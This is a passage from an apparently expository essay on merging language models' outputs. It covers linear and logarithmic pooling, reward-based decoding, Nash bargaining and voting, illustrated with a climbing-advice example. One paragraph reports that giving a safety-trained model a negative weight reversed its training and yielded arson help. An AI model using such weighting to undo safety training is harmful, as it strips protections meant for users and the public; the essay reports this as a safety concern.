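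The derivation of the logarithmic pool also shows how it relates to the utilitarian sum. Minimising $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$ is the same as maximising the weighted average of the expected log-probabilities plus the entropy of $q$, which measures how spread out $q$ is. If log-probability is utility, the logarithmic pool is therefore utilitarian with a bonus for randomness. Without the bonus, it would return GUIDE every time. The product of experts adds the same bonus to the sum of the expected log-probabilities instead of their average. With three models, the bonus therefore counts for a third as much, and the probability of GUIDE rises to .491.

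### A random model, or common ground

To sample from a linear pool, a system can pick one model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then draw an answer from that model alone. Social choice theorists call this procedure a random dictatorship, and Lee and colleagues use the term for linear pooling. Every model's views stay represented, because a model with a third of the weight determines a third of the answers, however unpopular they are.

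The drawback is that a single draw may produce an answer that most of the models nearly rule out. The climber gets STOP 29% of the time, although A and B each give it only 5%, and in almost nine out of ten of those cases C was the model drawn. The climber gets GO another 26% of the time, although C gives it only 1%. Over thousands of conversations, this divides influence proportionally among the models, but a climber who asks once gets one model's answer rather than a compromise.

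If the system always takes the most probable answer instead of sampling, it loses the proportionality too. It returns STOP every time, the answer that two of the three models rate lowest, because C concentrates its probability while A and B spread theirs. (Systems that average the probabilities of single tokens differ in another way, since they in effect draw a new model for every token.)

Logarithmic pooling favors answers that no model rates very low, which is why GUIDE comes first even though it is no model's most probable answer. The method depends on ratios between probabilities, so a drop from .02 to .01 hurts an answer as much as a drop from .8 to .4. Suppose C gave GUIDE .0008 instead of .08 and divided the difference among the other answers. GUIDE would fall from first place to last in the logarithmic pool, but only from .260 to .234 in the linear pool. If C gave GUIDE exactly zero,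 C would in effect veto it, because the logarithmic pool would exclude it whatever A and B gave it.

### Merging options and ruling them out

Statisticians and philosophers have compared the two averages for decades as ways to combine experts' forecasts. Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) is the classic review. Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) is more recent, and one of its motivating cases is a person with conflicting opinions about whether a mountain hike is safe.

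The main property in favour of linear pooling is that it gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling. Call GO and GUIDE together "climb now", and TRAIN and STOP together "not now". A system can pool the probabilities of the four answers and then add up the pairs, or add up each model's pairs and then pool the totals. Linear pooling gives "climb now" .517 both ways. Logarithmic pooling gives it .510 if the system pools first and .473 if it merges first, so the more probable recommendation depends on how finely the options are divided. Dietrich and List describe a theorem from the early 1980s which says that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that respect unanimity and compute the group's probability for any event from the members' probabilities for that event alone. Linear pooling therefore also prevents anyone from changing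 a result by adding or splitting options.

For a language model, every wording is a separate output. Suppose one model gives "hire a guide" .900, "take a guide" .001 and "don't go" .099, and another gives the same numbers with the first two swapped. Both put 90% of their probability on the same advice, but the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives "don't go" .62 because it is the only sentence that both models are reasonably likely to produce. This effect may well raise the probability of stock phrases, including standard refusals.

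Some dispute that the merging property is a virtue. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors which state Richard Nixon lives in and whether he is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials can show which professor to ignore about the state. A rule that gives the same result for the state with or without those answers wastes that information.

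Logarithmic pooling has a different property, which Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. The result is the same whether all the members update on a piece of shared information before they pool or the group updates afterwards. Updating by Bayes' rule means multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor that measures how well the new information fits that outcome, and then rescaling. If the factor is $L(y)$, model $i$ contributes $L(y)^{w_i}$, and since the weights add up to one, the contributions multiply to $L(y)$. In a product of three experts they multiply to $L(y)^3$, so the rule counts the same information three times.

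The simplest update is to rule an option out. As *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out, removing options from every model doesn't change the ratios among the remaining options in a logarithmic pool. Suppose a developer uses a content filter to forbid GO. If the filter runs after the models are merged, linear pooling puts STOP first, at .390 against .350 for GUIDE. If it runs on each model before merging, linear pooling puts GUIDE first, at .403 against .313 for STOP. Logarithmic pooling gives GUIDE .406 in both cases. With linear pooling, the advice can therefore depend on whether the filter runs before or after merging.

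Training a model to the optimum on a reward $r$, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, which has the same form as Bayes' rule. So if a developer trains every model this way on the same additional reward and then takes the logarithmic pool, the result is the same as pooling the models first and applying the reward once to the pool.

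No formula has both properties except one that adopts a single member's opinion. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports this conflict and also cites a sceptical response from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, who argue that a pooled distribution is not one person's belief and so need not behave like one. Their argument seems right for values. A developer can still ask which inconsistency would do more harm in a particular system, and sensitivity to wording looks like a serious one for chatbots.

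Dietrich and List consider linear pooling defensible as a fair representation of the members' opinions, but not as a way to find the truth. For that, they recommend geometric averaging when the members share all their information, and multiplication when each has private evidence. If several climate experts each reach a probability of .9 from a much lower starting point, using separate evidence, the group's probability should be higher than .9. Three prompts to one network draw on the same information, so their agreement isn't extra evidence that an answer is good. This is a reason to be wary of using the product of experts to combine value-conditioned models.

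### When every member gains

Joining a pool might leave every member better off, or it might only spread the losses. Lee and colleagues measure a member's welfare by the log-probability that its own model gives to the output. They then compare output drawn from the pool $q$ with output drawn from the member's own model:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log p_i(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_i}[\log p_i(y)]$$

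They prove that a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Each member's gain $\Delta_i$ equals the entropy of its distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i)$. A linear pool has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, and KL divergences are never negative, so the weighted average of the gains can't be positive. It is zero only if all the members' distributions are the same.

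Logarithmic pooling also fails when there are only two possible outcomes. If two members assign different probabilities to GO, and STOP is the only alternative, the pool's probability for GO lies between theirs. If both favour GO, the member that favours it more strongly gets a lower probability of GO than its own model would have given. If they favour opposite outcomes, each member gets a lower probability of the outcome it favours than its own model would have given.

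With three or more outcomes, some logarithmic pools benefit every member. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of .299, .001 and .700, and another gives them .001, .299 and .700. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives the third answer .953. The log-probability that each member assigns, on average, to the sampled answer is −.618 when the answer is drawn from the member's own distribution. It rises to −.531 under the logarithmic pool, which mostly drops the answers on which the members differ, and falls to −1.467 under linear pooling. If a system can only comply or refuse, at least one member must lose by this measure, but adding a third option, such as partial help, can allow both to gain.

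Such gains are not guaranteed, even with many outcomes. All three climbing models lose from the logarithmic pool, A and B by about .33 each and C by 1.56. Lee and colleagues prove that for some sets of models, no choice of positive weights makes every member better off. They also show that a member can gain while one of its components loses, so if one model represents a whole community, pooling may benefit that model without benefiting every faction in the community.

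The result also depends heavily on what members would get without the pool. It compares the pool with a random draw from the member's own model, which on the log-probability reading is worse than the model's most probable answer. In the three-answer example, either member would do better still, at −.357, by always returning the shared answer. If acting alone means taking the top answer, no pool can make a member strictly better off.

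### Averaging logits to combine rewards

A different argument for logarithmic pooling takes the rewards as utilities. For models that share a reference model and a $\beta$, the logarithmic pool is the utilitarian optimum, subject to the KL penalty. The ideal model for the weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta)$, and replacing each $r_i(y)/\beta$ with model $i$'s log-ratio gives

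$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_i} = \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}$$

The reference model cancels out because the weights add up to one, which leaves the logarithmic pool. Shi and colleagues call the method multi-objective decoding.

The cancellation does not work for the product of experts. Multiplying three such models gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}^3\exp((r_1+r_2+r_3)/\beta)$, which counts the reference model three times. With the invented reference model that gave the four climbing answers probabilities of .20, .50, .25 and .05, the product puts GUIDE first, at .49. But the distribution that maximises the sum of the three rewards, minus the penalty, gives STOP a probability of .81.

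Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study pools whose exponents can be any numbers, including negative ones. They show that raising the reference model's exponent above one is equivalent to adding a reward for text to which the reference model assigns high probability. They tune the exponents on a small set of examples with known right answers, so that the pool relies less on a faulty reward model. This tuning needs a trusted measure of success, which disputes about values usually lack.

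Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with parameter merging, which averages the networks' parameters to make one model. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than merging. It balanced harmlessness and humour less well than retraining, which takes far more computation. The 12.8% figure comes from reward models rather than people's judgements, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone are an incomplete argument, because systems can over-optimise them.

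They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the combination beat that model on coding (45.1 against 41.7), on two reasoning tests and on toxicity. With equal weights, toxicity fell almost to zero, but the coding score fell to 22.0, below the 26.2 of the weakest coding model in the pool.

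Negative weights are a safety concern. When Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for safer answers a weight of −4 and its partner a weight of 5, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combination answered a request for help with arson. The safer model's probabilities contain enough information to reverse its training, so no harmful model was needed. Anyone who can set the weights freely can do the same.

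Shi and colleagues prove that the derivation works for training penalties that, like the KL penalty, become infinitely steep as an answer's probability approaches zero. Under other penalties, such as total variation, any method that uses only the trained models can fall short of the best achievable reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

Their example uses no penalty. One reward gives answer 1 a score of 1 and answer 2 a score of −1, and the other reward does the opposite. One of answers 3 and 4 scores ½ on both rewards, which makes it the best compromise, and the other scores 0 on both. But one trained model always gives answer 1 and the other always gives answer 2, so their probabilities don't show which of answers 3 and 4 is the compromise. Models trained with a very weak penalty come close to this situation, since they put almost all their probability on one answer.

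A small error in training causes a limited loss. If every answer's log-probability is within $\mathcal{L}$ of its ideal value and the models' divergence from the reference model is at most $C$, the loss is at most $2e^C\mathcal{L}$. The condition on log-probabilities is strict because it covers every possible answer, and errors on single tokens can add up over a long answer.

Later work is mixed. *EMORL* (2025) tried logit averaging and measured a fluency score of only 0.16, which it attributes to merging predictions that don't fit together. Combining the models' internal states worked better. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that multi-objective decoding depends too much on the abilities of the individual models and takes a lot of memory and time. Its method merges the models' parameters first, then steers the merged model as it generates text.

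The 12.8% gain over parameter merging might also be smaller against a better merging method. Shi and colleagues' baseline merged separately trained models, and *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) finds that such models merge badly because their parameters drift apart. If developers instead train each model on a mixture that favours its own objective but includes the others, the merged model stays close to the specialists on every objective. The two papers don't compare their methods directly, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain.

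*Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that steer generation with several separately trained reward models. The reward model with the most variable scores dominates, whatever weight the developer gives it. Averaging logits has the same weakness when the language models differ in $\beta$ or temperature.

### From the minimum to the maximum

Linear and logarithmic pooling are two points on the scale that Chan and colleagues obtain by putting the models' probabilities into the power-mean formula, with weights. They write $\tau$ for the power and prove that each setting minimises a weighted sum of divergences from a family that includes both directions of KL. On the climbing example with equal weights, the main settings give:

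| Setting | GO | GUIDE | TRAIN | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ($\tau = -\infty$) | .036 | .286 | .500 | .179 |
| Harmonic mean ($\tau = -1$) | .063 | .366 | .410 | .161 |
| Logarithmic pool ($\tau = 0$) | .176 | .334 | .295 | .194 |
| Linear pool ($\tau = 1$) | .257 | .260 | .193 | .290 |
| Maximum ($\tau = +\infty$) | .221 | .203 | .128 | .448 |

TRAIN comes first below about −0.5, GUIDE between about −0.5 and 0.8, and STOP above about 0.8. STOP is the most probable option under C, the safety model, and it wins at the end of the scale that preserves each model's most probable option because C's distribution is the most concentrated. At the other end, the two autonomy models' low probability for STOP lowers its score, just as C's low probability for GO lowers GO's. So moving towards the minimum doesn't in general make a system more cautious.

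The minimum limits how far the merged distribution can exceed any one model's probability for an answer. In the example, it gives no answer more than 3.6 times the probability that any one model assigns, while linear pooling gives GO 26 times the probability that C assigns.

Chan and colleagues tested four settings on five kinds of task with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one set of tests they ran the same model with two different prompts and merged the results. They scored each method by the probability it gave to correct answers. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

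| Task and model | Better prompt | Minimum | Logarithmic | Linear | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting, Llama | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Database queries, Llama | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| School maths, Phi | 15.4 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| School maths, Qwen | 84.8 | 79.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

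The minimum and the logarithmic pool beat the linear pool in all five rows, but they don't always beat the better prompt alone. With Qwen on school maths, one prompt scored 84.8% and the other 66.8%, and every way of merging them scored below the first. On the multiple-choice test, merging did not improve on the better prompt for any of the three models.

The linear pool's weak results follow from simple arithmetic. Sampling from it means picking a model at random, so the chance of a correct answer is the weighted average of the models' chances:

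$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sum_i w_i \Pr\nolimits_i(\text{correct}) \le \max_i \Pr\nolimits_i(\text{correct})$$

Merging a model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time gives 70%. (The 39.3% for database queries is above this limit because the sampling method was approximate. In general the score moved towards the average of the two prompts as Chan and colleagues made the approximation more precise.)

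Logarithmic pooling can exceed the limit when models make different mistakes. Suppose two prompts each give the right answer a probability of .4, but one gives two wrong answers .5 and .1 while the other gives them .1 and .5. The linear pool gives the right answer .40, the logarithmic pool .47 and the product of experts .62. But the limit applies only to sampling. A system that takes the most probable answer would be right using the linear pool too, though it would be wrong using either prompt alone.

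### From right answers to disagreements about values

The example suggests that averaging logits helps on tasks because the models all lean toward the right answer and their errors partly cancel. Wang and colleagues work this out for yes-or-no questions. Suppose each model's log-odds for the right answer are a common positive value plus random noise, with enough noise that a single model is right 69% of the time. If the noise is independent across models, averaging the log-odds of nine models raises accuracy to 93%. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between any two models, averaging nine raises accuracy to only 75%, and adding more models can't raise it above 76%.

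When models disagree about values, their differences reflect those values rather than noise around a shared truth. Model C gives STOP .77 because its prompt favours safety, and cancelling out that preference would remove what the developer included the model to represent. Chan and colleagues also found that the gains from merging came mainly from examples where both prompts did moderately well, and that merging helped little where one succeeded and the other failed. Models conditioned on conflicting values will often resemble the second case, with one giving an answer a high probability and the other a low one. Chan and colleagues did not test dialogue or other open-ended writing.

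Some of the benefit should carry over to combining two value-conditioned models. Each can have quirks unrelated to its values, such as invented facts or broken grammar, and logarithmic pooling will tend to remove the quirks they don't share. But a low probability from one model counts against an answer whatever the reason for it, so this method treats a minority's considered objection to the majority's advice the same way as a quirk in the majority's favourite answer.

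The arithmetic that limits linear pooling applies to any fixed score, including how well an answer serves one party. That party's expected benefit under the linear pool is the weighted average of its benefits under each model. This average can't exceed the benefit under the best model for that party, but if benefits are never negative, a party whose model has a third of the weight keeps at least a third of what that model alone would give it. Logarithmic pooling has no such guarantee, as shown by its coding score, which was lower than every member's. Linear pooling may therefore protect a minority better, even though it loses accuracy on mathematics problems.

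The closest evidence on opinions comes from *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which compared language models' answers with people's on survey questions covering several topics. For each person, it fitted a weighted combination of models to that person's answers and tested it on held-out questions. These combinations consistently matched people better than the best single model did, and the match generally improved with more models. They usually did at least as well as the plain average, and often better.

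This supports using several models to represent one person, with weights fitted to that person's known opinions. It doesn't help choose weights between people who disagree. A combination fitted to the climber could predict the climber's views very well without settling how much influence the rescue volunteers should have.

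## Nash bargaining over outputs

One way to decide how much influence the climber and the rescue volunteers should each have is to ask what they would agree to. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but prefer different terms. He assumed that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences, and worked out how much each should expect to gain.

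### Nash's axioms and the product

Nash measures each person's utility from the disagreement point, so failing to agree is worth zero to both. Every possible agreement is then a pair of utilities $(u_1, u_2)$. The two people can also agree to a lottery, so if two pairs are available, every point on the straight line between them is available too. The solution has to meet four conditions, the last of which Nash builds into his definition of utility:

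- Pareto optimality: no available agreement is better for both people.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible agreements unchanged, they get equal utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number makes no difference.

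The only rule that meets all four is to choose the agreement with the highest product $u_1u_2$. To prove this, Nash takes the point with the highest product and rescales both people's utilities so that it becomes (1, 1). No available point then has utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a large symmetric square with one side on the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when only the original set is available.

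In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions, and under the solution Bill gives Jack a ball that Bill values at 2 and Jack values at 1. If Bill kept the ball, their gains would be 14 and 4, for a total of 18 and a product of 56. When he gives it up, their gains are 12 and 5, so the total falls to 17 but the product rises to 60.

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's solution still follows if one replaces Pareto optimality with individual rationality, roughly the condition that both people gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence condition instead and derived a different solution, in which each person gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Under that rule, removing someone's best option can leave them with less, even if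 nobody would have chosen that option.

### One output or a lottery

A system that merges language models could apply the Nash product to single outputs or to lotteries over outputs, and the results differ. If a model's utility for an output is the probability it assigns to that output, and the disagreement point is zero, the Nash product is the product of the three climbing models' utilities.

When the choice is limited to single outputs, the system always returns GUIDE, because GUIDE has the highest product, .0098. Nash's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes lotteries are available.

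For lotteries, the system multiplies the models' expected utilities. Suppose it returns GUIDE with probability $q$ and STOP otherwise. A and B each expect $.05 + .30q$, and C expects $.77 - .69q$, so the system maximises

$$(.05 + .30q)^2\,(.77 - .69q)$$

Taking logs and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{2 \times .30}{.05 + .30q} = \frac{.69}{.77 - .69q}$$

and so $q = .4275/.621 \approx .69$. The best lottery is about 69% GUIDE and 31% STOP. It gives A and B an expected utility of .257 each and C .295, for a product of .0194, nearly twice the product for GUIDE alone.

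We can check that GO and TRAIN should get no probability by dividing each model's utility for an answer by its expected utility from the lottery, then adding the three ratios. Moving a little probability to an answer raises the Nash product only if this total exceeds 3, the number of models. The totals are exactly 3 for GUIDE and STOP, 2.997 for GO and 2.19 for TRAIN. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also uses only GUIDE and STOP but splits the probability 52% to 48%, which is better for C.

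Sampling from the product of experts differs from both versions of the Nash rule. Its most probable answer is GUIDE, which the single-output rule also picks, but it returns GUIDE only 49% of the time and TRAIN 34%. The Nash lottery never returns TRAIN, because a lottery of 60% GUIDE and 40% STOP gives all three models higher utility than TRAIN does. The results differ because the product of experts multiplies the models' probabilities for each answer, while the Nash lottery first averages each model's utility over the answers and then multiplies those averages.

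### What happens without an agreement

A merged system needs a disagreement point, the outcome that applies if bargaining fails. The models don't actually negotiate, so a developer has to choose this point. It could be no output, a refusal, or the reference model's answer. Philosophers face the same problem when they apply bargaining to moral uncertainty, in which a person finds several moral theories partly convincing. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats the theories as the bargainers and considers several disagreement points, including the worst available result for each theory, a random draw among the theories' top-ranked options, and doing nothing.

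For the climbing models, with the reference model invented earlier, the choice has a large effect:

| Disagreement point | Worth to A and B | Worth to C | GUIDE | STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| Each model's worst answer | .05 | .01 | 73% | 27% |
| A random model's favourite answer | .27 | .26 | 73% | 27% |
| The reference model's answer | .31 | .12 | 92% | 8% |
| A refusal equivalent to STOP | .05 | .77 | 0% | 100% |

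The result shifts towards whoever has less to lose from disagreement. If C's fallback alone rises from 0 to .20, the probability of STOP rises from 31% to about 50%. The Nash product depends on proportional changes in each party's gain. A better fallback leaves C with a smaller gain from agreeing, so the same concession takes away a larger fraction of it.

Refusal favours C as the fallback here, though it may look neutral. C gets its favourite answer without an agreement, so no agreement can improve on it for C. In Nash's 1950 theory, neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. Nash extended the theory to include threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). A badly chosen fallback resembles a threat that the developer makes on one party's behalf.

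### A lottery that no group can block

Blair and Larson apply the lottery version to text. Their method starts with a tree in which each branch adds a token and each leaf is a complete statement. A reference model proposes a fixed number of tokens at each step, which keeps the tree finite. The utility of statement $X$ for person $i$, written $u_i(X)$, is the probability that the person's model gives it, and $u_i(p)$ is the expected utility from lottery $p$. The method then finds the lottery that solves

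$$\max_p \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log u_i(p)$$

Maximizing the sum of logs gives the same lottery as maximizing the product, and it makes the problem convex, so standard algorithms can find the best lottery without getting stuck at a worse one.

To generate text from the lottery, the system adds up the probabilities of all the statements below each branch of the tree. It then picks each token with probability equal to the total below that token's branch divided by the total below the current point. When these fractions are multiplied along a path, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving exactly the lottery's probability for the complete statement. For example, if GO reads "Go alone", GUIDE reads "Go with a guide" and STOP reads "Don't go", the system starts with "Go" 69% of the time and then always continues "with a guide".

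The resulting lottery lies in the core. This means that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make at least one member better off and none worse off. A group of two out of three, for example, would control two thirds of the probability, and the remaining third would be worth nothing to it. Formally, a group $S$ blocks a lottery $p$ if some other lottery $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(p') \ge u_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

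with strict inequality for at least one member.

Blair and Larson take the result from earlier work in social choice, and the proof is short. At the best lottery $p^*$, the ratios $u_i(X)/u_i(p^*)$ add up to at most $n$ for every statement $X$, as they did for the four climbing answers, so the same limit holds for any lottery over statements. If a group $S$ could block $p^*$, each member's ratio would be at least $n/|S|$, and at least one would be higher. The members' ratios would then add up to more than $n$, which is impossible.

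STOP, the utilitarian choice in the climbing example, fails this test. A and B together control two thirds of the probability, and by putting it all on GO, they would each get two thirds of .38, or .253, instead of .05. GUIDE, the best single output, also fails, because it gives C only .08, while C could get a third of .77, or .257, alone. Each of the four answers has some group that can block it, so only a lottery can be in the core here. The Nash lottery passes, though narrowly for A and B, who each get .257 and could secure .253 as a pair.

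Blair and Larson ran a blocking test on a small artificial tree of 81 statements, with three choices at each of four steps. They gave simulated agents random preferences and gradually increased their polarisation, meaning how strongly each agent favours some tokens over others. For each rule, they computed the largest factor by which some group could multiply the utility of all its members. That factor is about 5 for STOP in the climbing example. It stayed at 1 for the Nash lottery, so no group could block the lottery at any level of polarisation. As polarisation rose, the utilitarian choice became highly blockable, and a uniformly random choice became steadily easier to block.

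The Nash result follows from the theorem, so the test mainly checks the calculation. The utilitarian result is more informative, but the problem it shows arises partly because the rule returns a single statement. The statement with the highest Nash product can also be blockable when returned alone, as GUIDE is.

The guarantee also depends on setting the disagreement point to zero. If the fallback were the reference model's answer instead, C could block the lottery of 92% GUIDE and 8% STOP, because it gives C only .135.

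Computation is a more practical limit. With just two choices at each of 50 steps, the tree has over $10^{15}$ statements. Blair and Larson suggest shrinking the tree by choosing blocks of several tokens at a time. The lottery is then in the core relative to the remaining statements, meaning that no group can block it using those statements. But Blair and Larson prove that the Nash product can fall by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, if the blocks leave out a statement that two people both value at .9, and the best remaining one is worth .01 to each, the product falls from .81 to .0001.

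### Which compromise people prefer

The core is a mathematical standard of fairness that people might not share. The health care experiment by Moore and colleagues provides some evidence on the choice between the Nash product and the utilitarian sum. American adults picked the "best compromise" among three proposals for groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Because the questions involved many numbers, some participants also saw a bar chart whose total area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. To take part, people had to pass a 13-question test on reading such charts, and only 20% of those who took it passed.

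The researchers gave the same questions to several language models, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. GPT-4 was the main one. "Nash" and "Sum" below refer to scenarios where the rules disagreed, and "Shared" to scenarios where both rules picked the same proposal:

| Aid | People: Nash | People: Sum | People: Shared | GPT-4: Nash | GPT-4: Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
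| None | 54% | 17% | 42% | 88% | 40% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% | 83% | 45% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% | 93% | 65% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% | 90% | 45% |

Random guessing would score 33%. People favoured the Nash product's choice in every condition, even when they saw only the chart designed to show the sum. GPT-4 favoured it more strongly and never picked the sum's choice when the rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, GPT-4 did clearly better than chance only with the volume description. Claude 3 showed a similar pattern, and the older davinci-002 stayed close to chance throughout.

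A preference for equal splits could explain much of this. Benefits in these scenarios are only 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the product strictly favour different proposals only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, and another gives every group 51. Someone who always picked the equal split would match the Nash product in every such case without calculating it, but could miss the best proposal when the sum and the product agree. Maximin also selects the equal split in the cases where they disagree.

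Other comparisons strengthen the human result. Participants also favoured the Nash product's choice in scenarios with more varied numbers, and they strongly preferred it to maximin's choice where those two rules differed. They preferred it to the sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. However, the question asked for a "compromise", which may favour balanced outcomes. Participants also never had to choose between lotteries, so the experiment supports using the Nash product to pick one output more strongly than it supports Blair and Larson's method.

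Moore and colleagues also checked how often the two rules disagree in existing datasets. In one that lists the values for and against everyday actions, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases. In one of these, a man sends flowers to his friend's girlfriend in the friend's name, hoping to patch up the couple's relationship. The Nash product favors sending the flowers, but the sum favors not sending them.

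### Objections from moral uncertainty

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the most detailed case against Nash bargaining. They compare it with maximising expected choiceworthiness, which scores each option by a sum over moral theories, weighted by the person's confidence in each. Nash bargaining uses those weights as exponents. In 2019 they tentatively judged Nash bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote a milder verdict from the 2024 version of the paper, that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

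One objection is that the result depends on how a person divides up decisions. Suppose Jenny is equally torn between two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund work against human extinction or help for homeless people. The funding choice matters much more under theory 1, and the killing choice matters much more under theory 2. If she bargains over each choice separately, with each theory's worst result as the fallback, the solution is to toss a coin both times, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's numbers. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it. She lets the two die and funds the work against extinction, which is worth 9 out of a possible 10 under each theory. A chatbot that bargains separately over each reply would miss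 such trades between replies.

Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both choices together, so she should treat them as one. They admit that this needs an account of what someone is able to decide, but it explains why Jenny need not plan her whole life before bargaining. A developer determines how far ahead a chatbot can plan, so this answer gives less guidance for chatbots.

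Another concern is fanaticism, where a theory that a person thinks very unlikely determines the choice because the stakes are enormous on that theory. Nash bargaining has some protection against this because it is scale invariant, so multiplying all of one theory's values by a million doesn't change the result. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a bad disagreement point can remove this protection. Suppose a person has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and must choose between the two theories' favourite options. Suppose also that disagreement is about 200 times as bad as accepting the other theory's favourite on the 99% theory, but only equally bad on the 1% theory. Their formula then selects the 1% theory's favourite option.

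Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection to randomness is probably the most serious one for language models. Nash bargaining can rank splitting a donation across two causes equally with tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it, because each theory's expected utility is the same either way. They doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. In the climbing example, a lottery of 62% GO and 38% STOP has a Nash product only 0.2% below the best lottery's. If C gave GUIDE a probability of .079 instead of .08, that lottery would become the solution, and the system would usually tell the climber to go alone. The rule selects GUIDE only because it scores slightly higher than a mixture of GO and STOP, and being a compromise adds nothing to its score.

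In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explored an alternative in which each theory receives a share of a person's resources in proportion to their confidence in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into a marketplace. Each theory controls how its share is spent, and the theories make a deal only if all of them benefit. Suppose one theory favors funding fertility treatment and the other favors funding contraception. If half the money went to each, the effects would cancel out, so both theories do better if all of it goes to a malaria charity that both rank second.

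For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the person's confidence in it. The theories can make deals before the draw. For the climbing models, the disagreement point is then a random model's top-ranked answer, and the resulting lottery gives GUIDE a 73% chance and STOP a 27% chance.

Some people think it is wrong to leave serious moral choices to chance, so the paper also offers a version that picks the option with the highest probability after bargaining. The climber would then always get GUIDE. This removes the gamble but also C's protection. C would get .08 every time, less than a third of what its own share of the probability could secure.

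## Voting over answers

Many systems pick the most probable option without computing a lottery. They generate several complete answers, group the ones that match, and return the answer from the largest group. Researchers call this majority voting, although the winner needs only the most votes, not more than half.

If $a(y)$ is the final answer in a sampled text $y$, the rule returns

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a(y_i) = a]$$

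where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) made the method popular. One model writes out its reasoning several times, with some randomness, and the system ignores the reasoning and counts the final answers. Different lines of reasoning can reach the same answer, so the count estimates that answer's total probability over all of them. This beat greedy decoding on all four language models in the paper.

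### Who gets a vote

A developer who combines several models has to decide whether to count each model or each sampled answer as a voter. If each climbing model casts one vote for its most probable answer, GO wins two to one. If the system instead draws thousands of answers, the same number from each model, and counts each one as a vote, each answer's share of the votes approaches its average probability across the models. Those averages are the linear pool, so STOP wins with 29% of the votes.

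A change in a model's confidence can alter the sampled count even when the model's top answer stays the same. Suppose C gave STOP .60 instead of .77 and spread the difference proportionally over its other answers. C's single vote would still go to STOP, and GO would still win two to one. In the sampled count, STOP would fall to 23% and GUIDE would win with 28%. A developer who describes a system as "majority voting" could mean either procedure.

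### The most central answer

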